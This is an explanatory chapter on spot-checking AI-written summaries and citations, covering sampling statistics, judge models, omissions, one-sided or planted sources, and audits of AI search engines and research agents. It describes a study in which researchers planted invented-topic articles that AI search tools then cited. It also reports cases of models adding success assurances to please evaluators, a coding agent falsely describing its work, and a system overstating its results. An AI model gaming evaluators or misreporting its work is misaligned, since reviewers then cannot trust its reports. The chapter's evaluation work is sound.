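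An error rate below 10% says little about a single long summary. At exactly 10%, a 40-claim summary would have four bad claims on average. If errors were independent, an error rate of $r$ would give a starting probability of

$$p = (1-r)^n$$

For a summary with 40 claims, the even odds in the example correspond to an error rate of 1.7% per claim. Showing that a system's rate is below that takes about 175 checks with no errors found. Few readers will do this much work, but a company that processes thousands of summaries could do it once and give its reviewers the result.

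A judge model can reduce the number of human checks in such an audit. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses the model's ratings of all items to make an estimate based on a smaller, human-rated subset more precise, and calculates how many human ratings are needed. The more closely the model's ratings match the human ones, the fewer are needed. According to the paper, there is no widely adopted method for choosing this number yet.

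### When a few errors are acceptable

Bańka and Chudziak's reviewer rejects a summary after one bad claim, a rule that would reject almost every long research report. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the average report from OpenAI's Deep Research in mid-2025 had about 88 cited statements, 79% of which matched their sources. With about 19 mismatches in a report, ten random checks would find at least one 92% of the time. It is more useful to estimate how many errors such a report has and whether they matter.

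Industrial sampling plans set an acceptance number, the most defects a sample can contain for the inspector to still accept the batch. *Types of Sampling Plans*, from the documentation for SAS's statistical software, also describes double sampling. The inspector accepts or rejects the batch at once if the first sample is clearly good or bad, and otherwise draws a second sample and decides based on the total number of defects in both. To save time on clear cases, a reviewer of a research report might check ten claims, accept the report if all of them hold, reject it if three or more fail, and check ten more if one or two fail.

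An acceptance number above zero suits a background briefing better than a list of drug doses. NIST quotes Dodge's 1942 principle that inspection should be heavier for important characteristics and lighter for producers with a good record. A team could follow it by checking more claims in summaries that lead to important decisions and fewer from a system whose earlier summaries proved accurate.

### Choosing claims on purpose

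Random sampling gives every claim the same chance of being checked, but most reviewers have some idea which claims matter or look doubtful. They can use that knowledge to find more errors per check, though the error rate among the claims they check then no longer estimates the error rate in the rest of the summary.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a formula for deciding which AI answers to check first:

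$$\text{review value} = \frac{r \times c \times h}{t}$$

Here $r$ is how likely the answer is to be wrong, $c$ how easily a reviewer could correct it, $h$ how much harm it would do and $t$ the resources the review requires. They tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, with enough capacity to review a fifth. Ranking by $r$ alone and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, close to the maximum of 144 that could be reviewed. But ranking by review value picked about 102 wrong answers with enough evidence to correct them, compared with 43 for ranking by $r$ alone.

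The gain came largely from easy errors. The review-value ranking caught nearly all the altered numbers but none of the distorted claims of scope, because the researchers had assumed that scope errors are hard to correct. It also left more serious errors unreviewed, by the researchers' own measure of severity. A reviewer of linked summaries can make the same mistake by checking the numbers, which are quick to compare, and skipping a claim about "all customers" where the source has "some customers".

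#### What would change the decision

A claim matters most when an error in it would change what the reader does. In the outage summary, a manager deciding whether to compensate customers needs the share of failed requests, and an engineer deciding whether to change the release process needs the cause. If a decision depends on four of 40 claims, the reader can check all four in four minutes, at a minute each, with no sampling error.

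Dealing with a missed error can take far more work than checking the claim. Yang and colleagues found that when users challenged a coding agent's false claim about its work, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded working time, not counting the time users spent reading and typing.

A reviewer who finds no errors in four checks of this kind learns nothing about the other 36 claims. The reviewer also has to know in advance which claims matter, and that is hardest for someone new to the subject.

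#### What is surprising

Checking surprising claims first should find more errors, because they are more likely to be wrong than claims that fit what the reviewer already knows. This method is limited by the reviewer's knowledge, and it misses errors that sound familiar, such as the outdated drug dose in the earlier hospital example. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* warns that wrong explanations can be consistent enough to convince non-experts.

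#### What has no link

A missing link may be only a weak warning sign. Li and colleagues had AI models with web access judge the uncited statements in reports from OpenAI and Google, and the models found 96% of OpenAI's and 92% of Google's to be true. Cited statements matched their sources only 79% of the time in OpenAI's reports and 73% in Google's. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a statement can be true without matching its cited page, and one company's models judged all the uncited statements. Still, the results give no reason to think that unlinked claims are usually the bad ones, and the only unlinked claim in the outage summary was right.

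An unlinked claim is also the slowest to check, so it deserves the time mainly when a decision depends on it.

#### What a judge model flags

A judge model can read every claim and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. The judge in the calibration example missed 40% of bad claims and rejected 13% of good ones. In a bad 40-claim summary, it would flag about six claims, and a reviewer who read only those would overlook both errors 16% of the time. Confidence after a pass would be 0.86, compared with 0.58 for six random checks. If the judge tends to miss both errors or neither, as it might when they come from the same misreading, the 0.86 could fall as low as 0.71.

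Some judges do much better than that. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one human annotator found 46 unsupported claims among 101. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46, and GPT-5.2 missed one. But Gemini accepted only about 50 claims, so by the rule of three up to 6% of the claims it accepts could still be unsupported.

The question a judge model is asked also matters. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judge models rate explanations of why a request was denied. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a high rating, which doesn't help a reviewer decide what to check first. Their ratings barely separated good explanations from bad ones, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, two of the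 three scored above 0.9.

### When errors cluster

The AI Overview audit suggests that errors bunch together in some summaries. If errors were independent, an 11% error rate and 13 claims per summary would leave about 22% of summaries free of bad claims. Xu and colleagues found 42%. They also found 205 summaries in which fewer than half the claims held up, while independent errors would have produced one or two. Differences in length explain part of this, because two bad claims are a majority in a summary of two or three.

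Because errors cluster, the worst summaries are easy to catch. In a 13-claim summary, three random checks miss every bad claim 7% of the time if seven claims are bad, and 77% of the time if one is. The bad summaries that pass a spot check are therefore mostly those with one or two errors. Clustering also means that an audit of a whole system should draw its claims from many summaries, since thirty claims from two summaries would mostly measure the quality of those two.

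Errors can also cluster within a summary, for example when the system misreads one paragraph of the source. Clustering doesn't affect the odds of finding an error when the reviewer picks claims at random, but it makes a reviewer who checks only one paragraph more likely to miss every error. Suppose the 40 claims are in eight paragraphs of five, with both bad claims in the same paragraph. Checking one randomly chosen paragraph in full misses both errors 88% of the time, compared with 76% for five claims picked at random across the summary.

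People who check a summary from the top until they run out of time may be checking its most reliable part. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well each fifth agreed with the source. For Llama-3.1-8B and sources of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Summaries written by people didn't show this decline. Mistral-7B often did worst at the beginning instead, and all four models were small or are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current systems. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites three earlier papers with similar results. Checking one random claim from each section is a quick precaution.

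### When the writer can predict the check

Unlike bullets in a factory inspection, an AI system might adapt to the checks if its developers train it on the results. If reviewers always open the first five links, training will tend to improve the first five claims and not the others. A person who writes summaries for a manager could likewise learn to take more care with the claims the manager usually checks.

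There is little direct evidence of this for linked summaries, but models have learned to please automatic evaluators. In their study of coding agents, Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict how a computer environment would respond to an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the evaluator's scores without making the predictions more accurate. Some evaluators are harder to fool. In another test they cite, persuasive but irrelevant responses won less than 1% of comparisons.

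The simplest defence is to pick the claims at random after the summary is finished. This doesn't protect against padding, because adding true claims makes a fixed number of random checks less likely to catch a false one. A system can raise the number of claims, $n$, just by splitting true sentences into smaller claims. Checking a fixed share of the claims, instead of a fixed number, removes most of the advantage of padding.

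### Combining chosen and random checks

A reviewer with 20 one-minute checks for the 40-claim summary could spend four on the claims that the decision depends on, six on those a judge model flagged, and ten on a random sample of the remaining 30. The reviewer is then certain to check any bad claim among the first ten. If both bad claims are among the other 30, the reviewer misses them 44% of the time, compared with 24% for 20 purely random checks. On average, the plan catches more bad claims than random checks only if the first ten claims are more likely to be bad than the rest.

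The reviewer should also keep the results for flagged claims separate from those for randomly chosen ones. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) audited 500 claims that a program had marked as verified. People reviewed all 22 that a second screen had flagged and 120 picked at random from the other 478. The paper reports the two groups separately because combining them would overstate the error rate. If two of the six flagged claims in the example are bad and none of the ten random ones are, a combined rate of two in 16 describes neither group. The reviewer should correct the two bad claims and use the ten random checks to judge the claims that weren't checked.

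## Errors that following the links does not show

Suppose the shop's AI system rewrites its outage summary so that every link works:

"The outage lasted 48 minutes (line 1). A configuration change is the likely cause, and the review is not finished (line 2). About 97% of requests succeeded (line 3)."

Each linked line now supports its claim, but a manager who opened every link would still not learn about the eleven lost orders.

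### What the summary leaves out

Following the links does not show what a summary leaves out, because each link starts from a claim in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) write in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information "leaves no output span to inspect". To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source, as with the list of unlinked hunks for code.

One way to find omissions is to pick passages from the source at random and check whether each is reflected in the summary or could reasonably be left out. In the outage report, one randomly chosen line would reveal the lost orders a quarter of the time. The odds are much worse in a long source. A 10,000-word report has perhaps 500 sentences, and if only one of them contains an important fact that the summary lacks, a reviewer who samples 20 will find it 4% of the time. Random sampling suits a company that wants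 to know how often its system drops important facts, because the company can pool sentences from many sources.

For a single summary, a list of required items is usually quicker. For an incident report, the list might include the duration, cause, share of requests affected, harm to customers and remaining work. The rewritten summary doesn't mention harm to customers, and a quick search of the source would turn up line 4. The list only helps catch the kinds of omission that its writer thought of.

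#### Judge models and missing facts

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judge models can do this work on notes from medical consultations. AI scribes now draft such notes from a recording, and a judge model often checks the note against the transcript. The researchers paired 500 clean notes, each with a flawed copy. The copy lacked a particular fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered one in the other 202.

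Eight judge designs rated pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a flawed copy. When the flaw was added or altered content, the designs rated the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice a judge has only one note and no clean copy to compare it with. In that setting, no design reliably flagged more notes with omissions than clean notes. Two designs that asked for a yes or no on completeness flagged about 41% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean notes.

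Rewording the question, taking several votes and optimising the prompt automatically made the judges more or less strict, but hardly better at telling notes with omissions from clean ones. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one did help. Doing this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones, while doing it in one prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they did worst when the omitted fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the diagnosis referred to a finding that the examination section no longer recorded.

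People may be no worse at catching omissions than factual errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages with planted errors and caught a quarter to a third of the omissions, about the same share as for factual errors. But reviewing messages is a different task from checking summaries, and catching a third of omissions is still poor.

#### Which facts matter

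Checking for omissions requires judging which details are important. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details, the models' agreement had a kappa of only 0.18. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the graders and the details were different.

The program in *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) learns what is important from hospital summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. It predicts which sentences of a patient's record a clinician would have included, then lists the likely ones that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. In a blind review of 25 hospital admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline of language models. The program's standard is only as good as the old summaries, though. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written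 consultation notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections of notes, missing facts were the most common kind.

Karkehabadi and colleagues tried to detect omissions by changing one fact in the source, such as "eleven" lost orders to "forty", and measuring how much this lowered the probability a language model gave the unchanged summary. The probability should drop if the summary mentions the eleven orders and barely change if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of meeting summaries, the method scored 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the text scored 0.64. After the researchers adjusted for harmless rewording, their method's score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the signal came from wording rather than meaning.

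### Evidence from one side

Suppose the shop's hosting company writes its own report on the outage and blames a failed disk. The AI system reads both reports, and its summary gives the configuration change as the likely cause, with a link to line 2. Line 2 supports that claim, but a reviewer who follows the link won't learn that the hosting company blamed a failed disk.

Omission is harder to spot when an agent chooses its own sources. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a research agent's citations can be accurate even when its sources are an unrepresentative sample of the evidence, because what it finds early on affects its later searches and when it stops. *DeepTRACE* (2025) put debate questions to the "deep research" modes of several commercial systems and classed between 54.7% and 94.8% of the answers as one-sided, depending on the system. In one example, GPT-5's research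 mode gave one-sided answers both to a question framed in favour of a position and to one framed against it, so the reader's wording may have influenced which side it took. Those systems are about a year old, and newer ones may be more balanced.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents record contradictions as well as support. Their agent would build a graph of its sources, reasoning steps and claims, in which each connection has a type: "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A connection of the "supports" type also carries a strength between 0 and 1. They then define contradiction transparency as

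$$\text{CTran} = \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of conflicts between the agent's sources and $\mathcal{D}$ is the subset that the agent reports. In the outage example, there is one conflict, over the cause. A summary that mentions only the configuration change scores 0, and one that adds "the hosting company blames a failed disk", with a link, scores 1.

A reviewer could open a "contradicts" link as quickly as any other and so check for this kind of error. But $\mathcal{K}$ covers only the sources that the agent retrieved. If the agent never found the hosting company's report, $\mathcal{K}$ would not include the conflict, and the summary would look the same as if all the evidence agreed. Even among the sources it retrieved, an agent that overlooked a conflict while writing could easily overlook it again while building the graph. Rasheed and colleagues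 illustrate the measure with an invented example and don't test it on a working system.

#### Undisclosed interests

A source can also be one-sided because of who wrote it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, give the example of an answer that recommends a product on the strength of a review by a paid affiliate. The review supports the recommendation, so the link passes, but the reader would weigh it differently with the payment in view. Their audit asks four questions about each source:

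1. Is there a relationship between the source and the subject of the question?
2. Does the answer adopt the source's claim?
3. Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim?
4. Does the answer disclose the relationship?

The audit reports an omission only if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. If the evidence doesn't answer all four, the result is "unresolved", so missing information about a publisher never counts as proof that it is independent.

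So far the researchers have shown only that their program follows these rules. It gave the right result for all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown, and rejected 192 deliberately malformed records. The judgements in those records were synthetic. No independent people have yet labelled real answers, so nobody knows whether two reviewers would agree on, for example, the third question. The audit also doesn't look for contrary evidence, so it would miss the failed disk.

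### Poor and planted sources

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) gives separate scores for how well a source supports a citation's claim and how suitable the source is for the question. One citation scored 5 for support but 1 for suitability. Another attributed an invented claim to an authoritative source. In a third case, a Perplexity model cited a probiotic company's blog on whether probiotics protect swimmers from illness.

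#### Pages that AI systems wrote

Language models wrote some of the cited pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions that people had asked about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

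Pangram classed about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. In the researchers' own tests, Pangram misclassified none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, so the researchers treat 16% as a lower bound. If Pangram misses the same share of AI-generated cited pages and raises no false alarms, the true figure would be about 23%.

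An AI-written page may be accurate, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, and the audit didn't check whether these pages were. But such a page may repeat something another model made up, and a reviewer who follows the link would then find support for a claim that has no basis. Familiarity with websites is little help in spotting these pages, because only 2.9% of them were on the 25 most cited websites, and the rest were scattered over sites that the four systems mostly cited once or twice.

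#### An invented concept

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily an outsider can expose an AI search tool to a false source. They asked ten tools 120 questions each and recorded which websites the answers cited. Four of the tools were from the English-language web (Grok, ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity) and six were from the Chinese web, including Doubao and Kimi. Many of the cited sites let anyone publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15.

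They then invented a product and a concept that no website mentioned, and took a position on an existing matter of opinion. They wrote an article on each of the three for each of nine websites that the tools often cited, 27 articles in total, and included distinctive names, phrases and numbers as markers. They questioned all ten tools every day for a week, and eight cited the articles about the invented concept.

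| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages count only answers from the day a tool first cited an article on that topic. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one. The concept is the easiest case, because a search for it could find nothing else. The weak results for the opinion topic suggest that existing coverage offers some protection, although the topics differed in other ways. In a repeat with ten more invented topics, nine appeared in at least one tool's answers.

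The choice of website mattered more than the number of articles. In five matched comparisons, a single article on an often-cited website showed up before its counterpart on a rarely cited one, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. When the researchers deleted their articles after 11 days, several tools kept citing them until the experiment ended four days later. A reviewer who follows a dead link can at least see that something is wrong. While the articles were online, a reviewer who checked an answer against them would have found the invented details on the linked page.

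Reviewers often look for a second source, but it confirms a claim only if it comes from somebody who had the information independently, and a reviewer can't always tell that from the pages. Liu, Hong and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote another fictitious topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts across five websites. Doubao cited one of them within the hour. A reviewer searching for confirmation would have found a dozen more pages that agreed, all from the same order.

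### True parts, wrong picture

The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up as papers, was asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Rasheed and colleagues, drawing on an independent evaluation, report that its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more arithmetic operations and 18% more time. The system's paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. A link from the accuracy figure to the results would have led to the correct number, so to see the mistake a reviewer had to recall the original goal and look up the operation count or training time. The system's own review step checked the paper for internal consistency but didn't compare the measure with the goal.

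Overstated certainty is similarly hard to spot, because a plan and a finished action can be described with the same nouns and numbers. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found notes that recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it, and a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

#### How the census counted errors

Those notes come from the researchers' census of three commercial AI scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors as patients, US clinic encounters from a public collection and scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, so no real patient was involved. They searched for errors in three steps:

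1. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each received the full note and transcript, with the instruction to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to.
3. If they disagreed, GPT-5.4 cast the deciding vote.

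This left 618 confirmed errors, in 31.3% of the notes. Because several passes could find the same mistake, the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, each reviewed a random sample without knowing which candidates the panel had confirmed, and upheld 32 of 33.

#### Why some errors rarely pass

The share of candidates that the panel confirmed varied widely by kind of error.

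| Kind of error | Candidates | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 37 | 32.2% |
| Invented content | 395 | 97 | 24.6% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 78 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 46 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 25 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose is easy to confirm, because the number in the note differs from the number in the transcript. The panel could confirm an omission only by deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note, and overstated certainty only by deciding how firm the wording should have been. Somebody can nearly always defend leaving a fact out or calling a plan a decision, and the panel had instructions to accept any such defence.

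Many rejections were reasonable. A model re-read a sample of 40 rejected omissions and judged 65% to be immaterial or not required in that kind of note. Another 25% were facts that the note recorded elsewhere, and the model judged only 7.5% to be wrong rejections. The panel also confirmed about the same share of the omissions it rated highly important (15.3%) as of all highly important candidates (15.7%), so it wasn't stricter with omissions once it had accepted that they mattered.

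But a rejection didn't mean the note was fine. The two clinicians also saw 13 important candidates that the panel had rejected, mixed in with the confirmed ones, and called all 13 genuine failures. They accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, though, so they may have been inclined to agree with any flag.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the candidates again, with instructions to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing the note. It kept 79.0%, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. For text under the wrong heading, the share of candidates it confirmed rose from 4.3% to 88.5%.

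#### Error rates that count only what a passage can settle

Omissions made up 23.1% of the census's confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three earlier audits that used human reviewers. The products and consultations differed, but the standard of proof probably explains part of the gap. If the panel had confirmed omissions as often as invented content, it would have confirmed about 316 instead of 78, more than any other kind of error.

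Citation recall and precision, like the rates of unsupported claims that auditors report for search engines, go further than the census's strict panel and leave out omissions altogether. This can give the worse system a better score. Suppose one system writes 100 claims about a source and five lack support, while another leaves out every fact that is hard to state and writes 50 claims, of which one lacks support. The second system scores better, 98% against 95%, even if the 50 missing claims included the lost orders.

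Anyone comparing error rates needs to know which kinds of error the auditors looked for and how much proof they required. Fox and colleagues didn't search for biased language or mistakes in drug terminology, and they list both as unmeasured rather than zero.

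## Auditing AI search engines and research tools

An audit measures how often the pages a deployed system cites support its claims. Auditors ask the system hundreds or thousands of questions, save the answers and the cited pages, and check the claims against those pages. The results can help a company choose a system and give a reviewer doing spot checks a starting estimate of how likely a claim is to be unsupported. But published rates of unsupported claims range from about one in ten to more than nine in ten, partly because auditors use different methods.

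### The steps of an audit

1. Choose questions like the ones the system's users ask.
2. Save each answer together with the pages it cites, at the same moment.
3. Split the answers into claims and record which links belong to each.
4. Judge whether the linked pages support each claim.
5. Have people judge a sample of the same claims, to measure the judge's errors.

The choice of questions can greatly change an audit's results. In their 2023 audit, Liu and colleagues found that the same four search engines had an average citation recall of 63.4% on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% on essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Xu and colleagues audited Google's AI Overviews using searches that were trending in the US, just over half of which were about sport.

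Auditors need to save the answer and its pages together because both change. Xu and colleagues used a crawler, which opens and saves web pages, to repeat some Google searches on later days. When Google showed a summary both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the list of cited addresses in 0.24%. On average, two summaries for the same search shared about 16% of the addresses that either one cited. An auditor who checked one day's summary against another day's links would mostly be reading pages that the summary didn't cite.

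The best copy of a page to check is the one the system read. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) took the documents from the activity logs of the research agents they tested, which avoided problems with paywalls and later edits. Their agents were open-source programs that they could run themselves. Auditors of a commercial search engine usually have to download the pages afterwards, by which time the pages may have changed.

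People did all the judging in earlier audits. Liu and colleagues paid 34 crowd workers a dollar for each answer with links, and each answer took about four minutes to judge. Xu and colleagues used a judge model because they had 98,020 claims to check. One person would need about 840 hours to check them all at 31 seconds per statement, the time Guan measured when links led to passages.

Auditors who use a judge model have to show how often it is wrong. Xu and colleagues had two people relabel 100 of their judge's verdicts and published the results. Onweller and colleagues write that they adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they give no error rates.

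### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four systems: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, how-to topics and debate topics. Crowd workers judged the answers after passing a test on five sample answers. Three workers judged each of 250 answers, and any two of them agreed at least 82% of the time.

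The averages of 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision conceal large differences between the systems.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, rated 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The workers found YouChat's answers the most useful, although its links fully supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, precision fell as perceived usefulness rose, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the correlation comes from only four pairs of averages and the usefulness ratings differ by less than a third of a point. With so few points, the usual 95% interval runs from almost −1 to about 0.

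Liu and colleagues give a believable explanation, that some systems copied from their sources. Asked for an essay on whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced passages about biological evolution. Its links were accurate because the words came straight from the linked pages, but the passages didn't answer the question. A system that strays further from its sources can write a more relevant answer with less accurate links. Systems whose wording was closer to their sources did have higher precision (a correlation of 0.80, again across four systems).

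The answers date from February and March 2023, so the scores describe products that have since changed a great deal.

### Finding the source of a quotation

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, reports a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers picked 10 articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from every article. They gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

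The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, and also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

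Many links were useless even when the tool had found the right article. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages. Other tools linked to copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News, so a reader could check the words but would not reach the publisher.

Some failures may have occurred because publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. A tool that couldn't access an article should have said that it couldn't find it. Commercial agreements didn't ensure better results. The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to a group that has a content deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts.

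The test questions had known right answers, so the researchers needed little judgement to grade the responses. But people don't usually paste in a quotation and ask where it came from, so the 60% is not an estimate of the share of bad links in everyday answers. The researchers also ran each query only once, in February 2025, and the tools can answer differently each time.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

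Xu and colleagues ran their audit of AI Overviews from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Each day their crawler collected trending US searches from Google Trends and entered them in a browser with no history. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7%) produced a summary, and the rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. The crawler expanded each summary, saved its text and references, and downloaded the cited pages. A language model from xAI, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then extracted the claims and labeled them using the five labels described earlier.

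The judge found clear support for 84.6% of the claims and vague support for 4.4%. The other 11.0%, the audit's headline figure, failed. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another over 1.4%. Of the 7,491 summaries that the researchers could check, 41.9% had no failed claims, and in 61.8%, at most a tenth of the claims failed. Sixty-four summaries had no supported claims.

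#### How far to trust the 11.0%

In the human check of 100 verdicts described earlier, the judge made two mistakes and was too generous both times. But only 20 of those verdicts were "clear", the label that covers almost 85% of all claims. The judge got one of the 20 wrong, so the true error rate for that label could be anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. Each 1% of "clear" claims that actually had no support would add about 0.8 percentage points to the headline figure.

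Two other problems make the figure too high. The first is that the crawler didn't open references on social media and video platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which made up about 14% of all references. A claim that came from a video could therefore look unsupported. Of the 9,449 claims labelled incorrect or omitted, 5,658 were in summaries that cited at least one such platform. If the missing posts and videos supported all of those claims, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%, which Xu and colleagues present as a lower bound.

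That assumption is very generous, and it conflicts with the researchers' own labels. If a video supports a claim that a cited web page contradicts, the claim should become "ambiguous" because its sources conflict, and ambiguous claims still count as failures. Only the omitted claims could stop counting as failures, and changing those alone gives about 6.7%.

Pages that change by the hour cause the other distortion. A summary of today's weather may give the temperature correctly, but the weather site showed a different one by the time the crawler reached it, often hours or days later. Only 48% of claims passed in the Climate category, which consists largely of weather searches. School closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The weather problem makes the Climate figure meaningless, but it hardly affects the total, because the category had only 128 summaries. If these contained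 the average 13 claims each, their failures would account for about 0.9 of the 11.0 points.

#### An easier test than the reader's

The audit was also lenient because a claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. A typical summary cited eight pages. Google often links to a specific passage on a page, but the judge received that passage only as a hint.

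This can make a large difference, as the earlier comparison of 95% and 57% support for health answers suggests. The 95% comes from only 74 summaries, though, because few of the trending searches were about health.

#### Good sources and good claims

Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites, using a published score from 0 to 1 for news and information sites. Pages cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results from the same searches. This comparison favors the summaries because about half the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms. The top three search results scored slightly higher than the cited pages.

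Google has said that its summaries draw on top web results. In the audit, about 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Those websites were no worse than the others.

The researchers report that the credibility of the sources and the accuracy of the claims were largely independent, so a reader who sees a well-known newspaper cited beside a claim still has to open the link to check it.

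### Research agents

A research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with links. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models in this role. They took their questions from two existing benchmarks and told each model how to format its citations and how much to search. They then asked three things about every pairing of a sentence and a link:

- Does the link open?
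- Is the page about the same subject as the sentence?
- Does the page support the facts in the sentence?

A judge model answered the last two questions. A sentence failed the fact check if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Links that open | Pages on the subject | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
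| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 94% on working links and above 80% on relevance, but between 39% and 77% on the fact check. The three open models did worse on nearly everything and often failed to produce a report with citations. A reader who checks only that a link opens and looks relevant would approve most of the links that failed the fact check.

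#### What the fact check may have missed

The judge that rated relevance received each page cut to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't give a limit for the judge that checked facts. If the same limit applied, a correct claim would have failed the check when its evidence came after the cutoff. Research reports often cite long documents, so this could lower every model's score.

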